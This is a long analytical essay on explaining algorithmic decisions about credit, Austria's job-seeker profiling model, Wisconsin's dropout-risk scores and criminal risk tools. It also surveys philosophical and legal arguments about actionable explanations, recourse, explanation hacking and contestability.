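Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when they face a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision. It doesn't require the main elements to be ones the person can change.

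The Act originally set this right to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so applicants should probably not count on using it before December 2027.

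### Reasons and advice in the same letter

Cheon and colleagues proposed replacing the usual list of reasons with a list of responsive features, and giving people with fixed predictions no list at all. A US lender couldn't lawfully do this. If a past bankruptcy is the principal reason for a refusal, the notice has to include it, even if the applicant could more easily get approved by changing something else. Applicants with no recourse are also entitled to reasons.

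There is a reasonable case for changing the law. Congress wanted notices to be useful, but in the lending audit many standard lists included nothing that would have helped. Applicants also have limited patience, and if they can use only about four reasons, each unactionable one takes the place of one that might help them get a loan.

The case for keeping the actual reasons is stronger, in part because lenders make mistakes. A past default is normally among the least actionable reasons, but it may be the easiest one on the list to fix if it was recorded in error. The sample notices include the applicant's right to get a free copy of their credit report within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate. Someone who has never defaulted is much more likely to spot the error if the notice mentions a default. A list of responsive features might give income instead, and it would be correct, because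 the classifier would approve them if they earned more.

A lender allowed to choose the reasons most useful to the applicant could also leave out embarrassing ones, such as age or occupation, by arguing that the applicant can't do much about them.

The lender doesn't have to choose, though. Many US notices already contain two lists. If a lender relied on a credit score from a reporting agency, it must disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. The CFPB's commentary makes clear that this list can't stand in for the lender's own reasons. A third list, of changes that would lead to approval, could go below the other two. Lenders may design their own forms, and nothing in the commentary or Appendix C appears to forbid the addition. The applicant with 60 points might then read:

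- **Why we refused you:** your repayment record and your income.
- **What would change our decision:** no single change would be enough. You would pass if you reached our top bands for both income and time at your address. This is based on the scoring system we used on 5 December 2026.

The first part meets the legal duty and the second gives the guidance. If they were combined, an applicant who saw "time at address" among the reasons would wrongly conclude that it had been one of the main reasons for the refusal. For someone with a fixed prediction, the lender would use the second part to say that it had found no change that would work.

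Lenders may have good reasons not to volunteer this. They would have to work out what each applicant could change, and they would get it wrong for some. An applicant who spends two years following the advice will expect a loan, even if the lender has since retrained its classifier. Applicants can see from the date in the example that this might happen, but they may still be disappointed. As long as the second list is optional, a cautious lender will probably leave it out.

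Lenders already have a simpler way to give some applicants advice that works. Form C-4 combines a refusal with a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan. The lender has already approved the counteroffer, so the applicant can accept it without guessing how the classifier would respond to a different request. A counteroffer won't help someone who needs the full amount, or whom the lender would refuse at any amount.

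## Public scoring systems that rest on fixed traits

A lender can make a counteroffer instead of waiting for the applicant to change. Public agencies can often do more. An employment office can pay for a course, and a school can provide a tutor. A score based on traits people cannot change may therefore still be useful if an official who can help sees it. Austria built such a system for job seekers, and Wisconsin built one for school students. American courts and prisons have used similar tools for decades to predict reoffending.

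### Austria's job-seeker model

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), commissioned a model that sorts unemployed people by their chances of finding work. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes the method. The model rates someone "high" if they have more than a 66% chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. It rates them "low" if they have less than a 25% chance of getting at least 180 days within two years, and "medium" in all other cases.

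The model is a logistic regression. It adds up weights for a person's traits and converts the total, *s*, into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>). In the published short-term equation, a young Austrian man has a total of 0.10, or a 52% chance, if he left school at the minimum level, is healthy, worked steadily in services and lives in a district with plenty of jobs. These are the weights for personal traits:

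| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Female | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Care duties (counted for women only) | −0.15 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 |

Now take two Austrians who both finished an apprenticeship (+0.28) and had one short spell of unemployment in the past four years (+0.65), but otherwise match the young man's work record and district. One is a healthy man of 28, with a total of 0.10 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 1.03. The other is a woman of 52 who has care duties and a health impairment. Her traits lower the total step by step:

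| Person | Total | Short-term chance |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 28 | 1.03 | 74% |
| The same, but a woman | 0.89 | 71% |
| …aged 52 | 0.19 | 55% |
| …with care duties | 0.04 | 51% |
| …and a health impairment | −0.63 | 35% |

Only the man is rated "high". The woman could do little to change her rating, even without the care duties and the impairment. A last job in manufacturing instead of services would add 0.17 and bring her chance to 59%. A higher school certificate or a degree would lower it to 48%, because the model gives these a weight of only 0.01, compared with 0.28 for an apprenticeship. Ustun and colleagues proved that immutable features can put a linear classifier's threshold out of reach, and this is a real case of that result.

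Some of the other weights would make bad advice for jobseekers. Having been unemployed in at least three of the past four years adds 1.98, perhaps because seasonal workers soon return to their old employers. Having taken an AMS training course subtracts 0.21, presumably because the AMS sends struggling jobseekers on courses. *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), a set of training slides for AMS staff, acknowledges that the model uses correlations, not causes.

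Past employment influenced the ratings more than any fixed trait did, according to an AMS document published by epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group. Time out of work also mattered. Among people with complete records, the model put 4% in the "low" group at the start of unemployment, 45% after a year and 65% after two years. Sex made a clear difference to "high" ratings, which went to 39% of men but only 21% of women at the start of unemployment.

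The short equation is also only part of the system. Marte-Huainigg counts 96 models for different groups of people, lengths of unemployment and time horizons. Another document from epicenter.works describes a version of the short-term model with 371 terms, in which the effect of age, for example, can depend on sex. The AMS might therefore have given the two people above somewhat different scores from those calculated with the published equation.

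### What counsellors and clients were told

Counsellors saw the percentages and the rating on their screens and could print them out for clients. AMS's *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, a script from December 2019, set out how counsellors should answer clients' questions. They were to list the personal traits in the model, including sex, age and health, and offer to name the two criteria that had affected the client's rating most. If a client asked whether the rating could change, they were to say that the computer recalculated it regularly and that a new qualification or a move into another age group could alter it. Counsellors could also overrule the rating.

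The March 2020 slides for staff undermine part of this, because they state that the traits on the screen are especially conspicuous but are not the cause of the rating. A client who was told that age and health had counted most would reasonably have taken them to be the cause. About 30% of clients had no such text in their records, because the AMS produced it only for people with complete data.

Besides giving clients rated "low" an explanation, counsellors were to discuss the likely reasons with them, such as childcare, poor health or a shortage of local jobs. Under the script, they would then look for ways to deal with these problems. An outside organisation would offer workshops, health programmes and help with applications. A woman of 52 can't change her age, but a counsellor who knows that employers are rejecting her because of it could offer one of them a temporary wage subsidy.

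It isn't clear which rating a client should have wanted, because the AMS planned to spend less on people with high chances and concentrate its resources on those with medium chances. In the example, the woman's lower score would therefore have moved her into the favoured group. The AMS also planned to support people over 50 and people with registered disabilities whatever their rating. Clients who fell from "medium" to "low" had the most to lose, because counselling from the outside organisation was meant to replace much of the usual help.

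This plan assumed that expensive programmes help people less if their chances of finding work are low. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation of the Austrian model, found no systematic evidence for this and concluded that moving resources away from these people would not bring the expected efficiency gains. The AMS needed to know how much a course would improve a person's chance of finding work, which is different from the chance itself.

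### The legal fight over a dead system

Austria's data protection authority banned the model in August 2020. Counsellors would have had to use it from January 2021, according to *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), a decision of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the country's highest administrative court. The AMS won its first appeal, in December 2020, but that court sent the case back for a new review.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again sided with the AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court found no prohibited automated decision-making, because counsellors kept full power to decide and could overrule the score. The authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal.

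The model is lawful under the latest ruling, which Eurofound says supports its "continued use", but it is defunct. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with the system in autumn 2020. AMS head Johannes Kopf put the loss at about €2.5 million and ruled out a revival.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) ran for much longer, from 2012 to 2023. It estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time and labelled the student as low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, list its inputs, of which there were more than 40:

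- personal traits and circumstances, such as race, sex, disability and whether the family's income was low enough for free or cheaper school lunches;
- the student's record, such as attendance, test scores, suspensions and changes of school;
- facts about the student's year group, such as its size, its average scores and the share of students who were not white.

A 13-year-old could improve their attendance but could not change most of the other inputs. In any case, the scores were for staff. School counsellors used them mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first, and about two-thirds of districts logged on each year. Unlike refused borrowers in the US, students received no notice. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin describe their shock at discovering the system late in their third year of high school, and object that their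 skin colour had counted towards the label.

The labels did sort students by risk. About 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and under 70% of those labelled high risk. But a school wants a high-risk prediction to turn out wrong, because that may mean its help worked.

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off, to test whether the labels helped. DEWS added a margin of about 0.03 to each student's predicted chance of graduating and labelled the student high risk if the result was below 0.785. Students at 0.784 and 0.786 are practically identical, but the department advised schools to attend to the student at 0.784 sooner. If students just below the cut-off graduate at a higher rate than those just above it, the label is probably the reason. The comparison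 used students within 0.01 of a cut-off, in districts that logged on at least once a year.

| Change of label | Effect on the graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be a major success, about the same as the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. When Perdomo and colleagues doubled the width of the comparison, the estimate for the high-risk label fell by half, to 2.4 points. The design can't detect benefits that don't depend on the label, such as those from a counsellor using the system to start conversations about every student.

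If the labels achieved little, it may be because schools didn't know how to act on them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for using the scores and did not systematically record what schools did, so nobody can tell whether the help didn't work or was never given. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a separate randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools, where chronic absence fell slightly after a year but suspensions and low grades did not.

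### Scoring schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models, one on all the available features and the other only on facts about schools and districts. They used each model to select the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk, the same share that DEWS labelled high risk. Of the students selected with the first model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected with the second.

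Suppose a tutoring programme raises anyone's chance of graduating by five percentage points, unless they were almost certain to graduate anyway. Giving it to 1,000 students from either group would produce about 50 extra graduates, so using the more accurate model would not increase that number. This assumes the programme works equally well for both groups. The students picked by the school-based model had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond more to help, or need it less.

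An explanation from the school-based model would show the state where to send money, but it would be useless to a student, who can't change the district's poverty rate or the average maths score. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predicting at this level is a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Smaller classes and better buildings are also possible responses to a school's score but not to a single student's.

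However, the school-based model misses struggling students in good schools. These students, whose chance of graduating was below 90% according to the full model, made up 10% of students in the test data. Perdomo and colleagues expect the students' schools to have more staff time to spare for them.

The individual scores also had a fairness problem, but in an unexpected direction. Among students with an actual 80% chance of graduating, DEWS gave white students a score of about 0.35 and other students about 0.6. Schools that started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first. The students who were not white lost out by being labelled too rarely if the label brings help, but they lost less than their white classmates if it mainly lowers teachers' expectations.

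The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) removed the scores from its website for districts on 12 October 2023 and called this a pause while it looked for tools that better met schools' needs.

### Static and dynamic risk in criminal justice

Criminal justice specialists have debated changeable features for much longer than machine-learning researchers have. They distinguish static risk factors, such as age at first arrest, which no treatment can alter, from dynamic ones, such as substance use, which can change.

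*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017) traces four generations of tools for assessing offenders. In the first, from the 1920s, clinicians interviewed offenders to choose a treatment. By the 1970s, critics considered this subjective and inaccurate, and many officials had come to believe that rehabilitation didn't work. The second generation used regression and relied almost entirely on static factors, mainly age and criminal history, which seemed objective and predicted reoffending well.

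Prison and probation staff could do little with a static score except decide whom to hold. From the 1980s, reformers who wanted to reduce reoffending and imprisonment pushed for tools that could also guide treatment. The third generation of tools added dynamic factors, such as employment and substance abuse, known as "criminogenic needs". The fourth added traits that affect how someone responds to treatment, such as self-esteem.

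Barabas and colleagues report that many of the dynamic factors predicted reoffending less well than the static ones. Practitioners accepted this because the dynamic factors gave them more treatments to choose from. It is much less certain whether those treatments worked better as a result. The experiments the paper cites test treatments or forms of supervision, and none compares offenders assessed with dynamic factors against similar offenders assessed without them. The paper also cites a survey that found only 16% of evaluations of US criminal justice programmes used randomised experiments.

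A dynamic factor can also be the wrong thing to treat. Barabas and colleagues borrow an example from Prins and Reich, in which heavy policing of a neighbourhood causes both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts re-arrest, but even if a therapist reduced the resentment, the arrests would continue because the policing hadn't changed. Similarly, the cough drops that got a visitor past a hospital's Covid screening suppressed the cough without treating its cause.

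Important causes can also be missing from the list. If nearly everyone who gets arrested is poor, poverty will not help a model predict which of them will be arrested again, even if it is a major reason they were arrested.

Barabas and colleagues conclude that people debating the accuracy and fairness of these tools neglect what the tools are for. Imprisonment can weaken family ties and job prospects, which makes reoffending more likely, so a tool used mainly to decide whom to lock up may help cause the crime it predicts. They propose using machine learning to identify possible causes of crime, then testing treatments aimed at those causes, in randomised trials where possible. They argue that even when courts decide on release before trial, they should consider what support or conditions would reduce the risk.

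I would put less weight on one of their claims, that static risk can only suggest what *not* to do.

A score based on fixed traits can show an official whom to help, but not how. Wisconsin's schools, for example, could offer tutoring to a student whose score depended mostly on race, family income and past test scores. A judge who must decide today whether to release someone also needs some prediction, because testing better treatments takes years.

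Dynamic factors can also harm the person being scored. Unemployment is a sensible reason to offer someone job training, but if a judge sees a score that counts it, it can become a reason for a longer sentence. Barabas and colleagues note that judges have cited scores meant for probation in this way. Defendants usually get the final score but have no right to see the calculation or the data behind it, which makes it hard for them to object.

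### How far these cases generalise

Austria's published weights show that a public agency built a model in which age and sex could decide a person's rating, but not how many other agencies have done so. These systems are also unusually well documented, partly because journalists, campaigners and courts took an interest in them. Less well-documented systems may be better or worse.

None of the agencies tested one explanation against another. The AMS deleted its system before the planned national launch, so there is no record of whether clients given the explanation "your age and your health" gave up, complained or accepted help. Wisconsin's evaluation measures the effect of a label, and staff might have acted differently if they had also seen which features produced it.

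School-level prediction works in Wisconsin because rich and poor families live in different districts. Perdomo and colleagues think the result may hold in Minnesota or Illinois but warn against applying it to places as different as New York City.

The comparison with lending is even weaker, because a bank usually has no further dealings with a 62-year-old it refuses, whereas a school or an employment office still has a duty to help. A reason that the person cannot change, such as age, may therefore be useless in a bank's refusal letter but useful to a counsellor who has some help to offer.

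## Arguments for and against judging explanations by actionability

People who say that unactionable explanations give little guidance often conclude that lenders and agencies should prefer explanations people can act on. This is a moral claim that no experiment can settle, because it depends on what an institution owes the people it turns down. Philosophers and lawyers have argued both sides.

### The argument from planning

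Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, start from the way people make plans. Someone may want a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. If the lender refuses, every later step fails too. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A good life includes pursuing goals over months and years.
2. Nobody can sensibly do this without trusting that, if a step fails, there will be some way to put it right.
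3. Algorithms and bureaucracies now decide whether many of these steps succeed.
4. So people need a dependable way to reverse unfavourable decisions, and they need to know that they have it.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano treat recourse as what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a robust good, which delivers a benefit across many possible circumstances and not only the actual ones. A friend, for example, does you favours now and would still do them if it became inconvenient. Similarly, a person with recourse could get an unfavourable decision reversed even if things had gone wrong in some other way, so one successful reapplication doesn't amount to recourse in this sense. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also offer a Kantian argument that recourse protects the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, on which human dignity rests.

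The argument is persuasive about recourse, but its conclusion is only about what people can do. To draw a conclusion about what a refusal letter should contain, we need another premise, that actionable explanations are what give people recourse. This premise has two difficulties.

One argument against is that advice can go out of date. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who learns the grade cut-off for a computer science major, retakes some classes to reach it, and finds a year later that the cut-off has gone up. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) simulates many people acting on such advice and measures how often they get the result they want. Across nine versions of the simulation, advice was rarely reliable over 50 rounds, and the paper warns that such advice can falsely promise rewards. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) finds that advice can expire even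 when the method that produces it takes account of causes.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would make the advice binding. The institution would either honour it until a stated expiry date or apply the milder of the old and new rules. This would protect the student, but it would also require a lender to approve some people whom it now expects to default, so lenders would probably choose short expiry dates.

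The other difficulty is that people also plan around what they can't do. The applicant over 60 with low savings would plan better knowing that the lender refuses everyone of that age. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano partly accept this. They discuss a would-be pilot whose eyesight is too poor and whose only options are risky surgery or a transplant. Recommending surgery would imply that she has only herself to blame if she declines. They suggest limiting how burdensome a recommended action can be. If even the easiest route exceeded that limit, the notice would still describe it, but to explain why recourse may not be worth pursuing. So the planning argument supports some explanations that hardly anyone could act on.

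### Explanation hacking

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, object to what they call the recourse-first view, that feasible and actionable explanations are ethically preferable to others. In their example, a bank's AI system rejects a 65-year-old's loan application, and two counterfactuals are true:

- **Retirement:** the applicant would have got the loan if they had been five to ten years younger.
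- **Debt:** the applicant would have got the loan with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year.

Age counted most in the decision, and the retirement counterfactual is nearer than the debt counterfactual. A bank that selects explanations for their feasibility will still send the debt counterfactual. The letter will be true, but the applicant won't learn that age was the main obstacle.

Set out in steps, the argument is:

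1. A single decision can have thousands of true counterfactuals, so someone has to choose among them.
2. "Feasible" is a loose standard, and many counterfactuals meet it.
3. The institution that chooses may have an interest in hiding some of its reasons.
4. So a policy of choosing feasible explanations lets it hide the reasons that mattered most while appearing helpful.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until they get a statistically significant result. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, had already argued that the debt counterfactual is a recommendation, not an explanation, because it suggests an action and leaves out the fact that made the most difference.

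Feasible explanations can also shift responsibility onto the people who receive them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give an example that they admit is silly. A fire spreads quickly through a block of flats because the developer used flammable materials that broke the safety rules. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had installed several fountains along the walls instead of keeping books and furniture there, which they could do in their next flat. A bank does something similar when it refuses an applicant because of their age but gives them advice about debt.

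They propose an understanding-first view instead, in which an explanation should give the core reasons for the decision, whether or not anyone can change them. An applicant who wants advice could also get it, but it would be called a recommendation. They also want researchers to "pre-register" their methods by declaring their assumptions in advance and then sticking to the results, even if they are unwelcome.

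A defender of recourse could reply that the debt counterfactual also helps the applicant understand the decision, because it correctly describes how the classifier behaves. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh respond by comparing the applicant to someone who knows only that the moon's gravity slightly affects an apple falling from a tree. That person doesn't understand why the apple fell.

More seriously, they acknowledge that they have no method for finding the core reasons. Which counterfactual is nearest depends on the distance measure, and no measure is objectively correct. In the made-up scorecard for the US notice rules, two officially acceptable methods put different reasons first. A bank could therefore also hack the core reasons by picking the measure that makes age look minor. Pre-registration seems to do more to prevent hacking than the understanding-first view itself, because it would make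 hacking harder whichever kind of explanation the bank sent.

### What the explainer has to assume

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, question whether institutions can give good advice even if they want to. They examine explanations that single out a few features, including counterfactuals and the reasons in US refusal notices. Such explanations are useful only if four assumptions hold.

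| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A change in a feature corresponds to an action | "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working more hours or changing jobs, and a new job resets the length of employment |
| The lender's data show how changes in different features compare | One lender's data may equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000 |
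| Only this decision matters to the person | Someone advised to stay in a job may need to leave it for better health insurance |
| The classifier is stable, responds in one direction and only approves or refuses | It may prefer people with two to four years in a job to people with five or more, and the lender also sets an interest rate |

As an example of the second failure, suppose an applicant could get approved either by earning $8,000 more or by staying in the job for another year. The first lender's scale treats $8,000 as equal to 1.6 years in the job, so waiting is the smaller change. The second lender's scale treats it as equal to 0.8 years, so earning more is the smaller change. The two lenders give the applicant opposite advice without having asked which change would be easier.

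A lender could ask applicants about their personal limits, as some methods do. But useful advice might depend on an applicant's health, a new baby or plans to go back to college. To respect people's choices, the lender has to collect private information about them, even though privacy is itself part of autonomy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. Unlike a lawyer, who also hears private information, a lender has no duty to act in the person's interest. It could, for example, tell an applicant how to qualify for its most profitable interest rate without mentioning that a cheaper loan was within reach.

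The same advice can also be harder for some people to follow than for others. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that raising a test score is a much greater burden for students short of money and time than for those who can pay for tutoring and several attempts.

Barocas and colleagues want lenders, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests. They don't conclude that lenders should stop giving advice. Their criticism also applies to US-style reasons, because someone has to decide which shortfalls are the largest. But most of the assumptions matter only if the recipient is going to act on the explanation and reapply. "You would have got the loan as a man" describes a past decision, so it requires no estimate of effort and no promise about next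 year's classifier.

### Changing the next decision or challenging the last one

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) centers on the difference between recourse, which helps people change a future decision, and contestation, which helps them change a past one. The paper defines contestability as having information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. People seeking recourse take it for granted that the decision was sound and that the institution is cooperating, whereas people contesting a decision suspect an error that the institution may prefer not to disclose.

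An explanation meant as advice has to include features a person can change, but someone complaining of discrimination needs to know about features that should not have counted, such as race, gender or age. People mostly can't change those, so an institution that gives only actionable explanations leaves out many of the ones that a discrimination complaint needs.

Huang and Grote use this point against the understanding-first view as well. In their example, a classifier rejects a job applicant called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he had been white. They argue that this second fact should be enough for him to contest the decision, even if race wasn't the main reason for it. An explanation that gave only the main reason might leave that fact out.

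To rule out discrimination, someone also has to check combinations of changed features. A woman who isn't white might still fail as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but succeed as a white man. Two yes-or-no features give three counterfactuals to check, five give 31, and *n* give 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1.

But many classifiers don't record these traits. US lenders may not score an applicant's sex, so a lawful classifier has no such feature to change, and the "as a man" test can't be run directly. The classifier can still treat men and women unequally through a stand-in such as occupation, which the applicant seems able to change. An explanation that names an actionable feature can therefore be evidence of discrimination, if the recipient knows what the feature stands for.

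### How much a single explanation can prove

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that counterfactuals, LIME scores and Anchors rules can show, at best, that the classifier makes an error *somewhere near* the applicant.

A counterfactual explanation may show that an applicant almost identical to the one refused would get the loan. If two people that similar should get the same decision, the classifier must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the second applicant rather than refusing the first. Sometimes the different decisions are justified, as when one applicant is 17 and the other is 18.

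Freiesleben and colleagues disagree with Huang and Grote less than they seem to. Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, whereas Huang and Grote ask only for enough to start a review. Freiesleben and colleagues also accept the lender's own standards and look for mistakes in applying them. A woman who learns that she would have got the loan as a man can object to the standard itself, without showing that the classifier misjudged her chance of repaying.

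For overturning a decision, they recommend three other kinds of evidence:

- **Wrong data.** The applicant proves that a recorded value is false and that the classifier would have decided differently with the true one.
- **Missing facts.** A student whom a classifier accuses of cheating produces handwritten notes and early drafts.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The lender could have trained many other classifiers in the same way, and some of them would have approved the applicant.

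The third gives a lower bound on the chance of error. Suppose 70% of these equally good classifiers would refuse the applicant and 30% would approve. If refusal is the right decision, 30% of them are wrong, and if approval is right, 70% are. A classifier picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. The figure is weaker evidence once the lender has refused, because the lender's classifier was right if refusal was the right decision. Still, an applicant who learned that three in ten equally good classifiers would have approved them would have a decent case for a second look, even though this information doesn't name any feature.

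When a decision rests on wrong data, the actionability of an explanation may not matter. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, who can't get a mortgage because the bank's system has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. If the bank's letter gives the ratio she would have needed, and hers is already below it, she'll notice the mistake. If the letter recommends a larger deposit, she probably won't, although the advice may be good. It would be easier to show her the data and ask whether they are right. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would have every letter of advice state that applicants who already fit the recommended profile can appeal, and that others can make the changes by a specified date.

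Real disputes provide some evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system won or got a substantial settlement in 101 of 109 (93%), compared with one of 11 (9%) for people with no access.

Stewart warns that these figures almost certainly reflect which cases reach court, and doesn't claim that access caused the wins. The coding may also exaggerate the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and plaintiffs who can do that are likely to have stronger cases anyway.

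In one successful case, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle an age discrimination claim by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. According to Stewart, the company's hiring algorithm filtered out applicants over 55, and the agency could show this because it had results for many applicants. A rejected applicant with only their own letter would have found this much harder to show, even if the letter had mentioned age.

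Stewart would let people test a classifier by changing their own data and seeing whether the decision changes, and so would Huang and Grote. Aisha could enter the correct ratio, and Kenji could change his recorded race. The institution would no longer choose which counterfactuals they saw, so it would have fewer opportunities for explanation hacking. But enough queries could reveal private data or let someone copy the model, so Huang and Grote accept a limit on the number. Someone with ten queries can't check all 31 combinations of five traits. Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who know from earlier disputes which queries are worth making.

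### Treating like cases alike

Geng and colleagues offer another reason to value an explanation that gives no advice, which is that it can assure people that the institution treated them fairly. In their life-insurance example, the insurer refused Bob but not his friend Charlie, who also smokes, so Bob suspects unfair treatment. The argument is:

1. From the rule, Bob learns that the insurer refuses *everyone* who smokes and has a blood pressure of 140 or more.
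2. An insurer that gives everyone who meets the same conditions the same answer treats them fairly.
3. So the rule assures Bob that the decision was fair.

The rule does cover Charlie's case. If it has no exceptions, Bob can work out that Charlie's blood pressure must be below 140, so the insurer didn't bend the rule for him.

The argument fails at its second step. In a variant that Geng and colleagues do not present, the insurer refuses everyone born in a certain country, including Bob. It treats him exactly as it treats everyone else born there, but that equal treatment is itself the wrong. Applying a rule without exceptions rules out favouritism, but it can't show that the rule's conditions are acceptable. Smoking and blood pressure sound fair in the original example because most people already accept that insurers may consider them.

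The changed rule is still useful as evidence for a complaint, but the insurer may be able to offer a different rule instead. Suppose it refuses all women and all smokers with high blood pressure. A woman who smokes and has high blood pressure meets both rules. If the insurer gives her only the second, her explanation is true and consistent but conceals the first. She may give up smoking, lower her blood pressure and apply again, and the insurer would still refuse her. So explanation hacking is possible with rules as well as with counterfactuals, and a reassuring rule deserves as much suspicion as convenient advice. Besides, most of the rules that Geng and colleagues got from Anchors and MinSetCover had exceptions, and rules with exceptions can't support even the limited assurance.

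### Whether the target is worth reaching

All these arguments assume that the applicant wants what the classifier controls. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, from May 2026, questions this assumption. It takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that change a person and are hard to reverse. People drift, rather than opt, when they enter a new life because of circumstances or a process already under way. An AI system creates the illusion of opting when it makes people feel that they are choosing a future, even though it has already narrowed and ranked the futures they consider.

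One of the paper's examples is a student who picks computer science because AI has made it look valuable, just as AI is reorganising the entry-level jobs the subject used to lead to. According to the paper, recourse has a similar limitation because someone else has already decided what outcome it leads to.

This criticism seems overstated for an ordinary loan. Someone who needs a car to get to work had that aim before the bank's classifier was involved. The criticism is more convincing when following the advice would change someone's life. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a teacher who learns that she would have got a loan as an engineer. If she retrains for that reason, she will have made one of the biggest decisions of her life to suit a lender's model. An explanation based on a fixed trait wouldn't push her into anything, but it wouldn't help her decide what to want either. The example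 is therefore a reason to be cautious about drastic advice, but only a weak reason to prefer unactionable explanations.

### Who should act

When only immutable features prevent a person's approval, the person can't gain it by changing, but somebody else might be able to change the result. Who should do so depends largely on whether the feature ought to count. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish features that affect a decision from features that should affect it. They mention a résumé-screening tool that favoured applicants called Jared, although an applicant's name obviously should not have affected the decision.

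The pilot's eyesight should count. The airline has no reason to change its standard. It can help her most by giving her a clear answer early, so that she can train for something else.

If the feature shouldn't count, the responsibility moves to the institution and the model's designer. The rejected applicant can complain, but only the designer can remove the feature or replace it with a better one, such as whether someone has defaulted recently instead of whether they have ever defaulted. Only the institution can reconsider the people it has already refused. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think designers should also consult affected people and outside experts when deciding which features people can change. They point out that an undocumented immigrant may be unable to open a savings account, which Ustun and colleagues treat as actionable.

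Some people may be unable to make even a complaint. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer won't pay for a treatment because of a wrong label. They argue that relatives or an appointed representative should be able to act for such a patient. Most definitions of recourse, however, consider only what the individual can do.

Critics might say that focusing on individual refusals distracts from the insecurity that makes a refusal so damaging. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that society can work on both, and that recourse already exists for people who can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled. They also suggest connecting the two problems by counting how often the easiest route to approval is too burdensome to recommend. A high count would suggest that the system needs reform, rather than the applicants. The lending audit by Cheon and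 colleagues produced a stricter version of that count, covering only people with no route at all, and it differed widely between classifiers that were about equally accurate. Applicants could not have changed that difference, but a lender could have chosen the classifier with the lower count.
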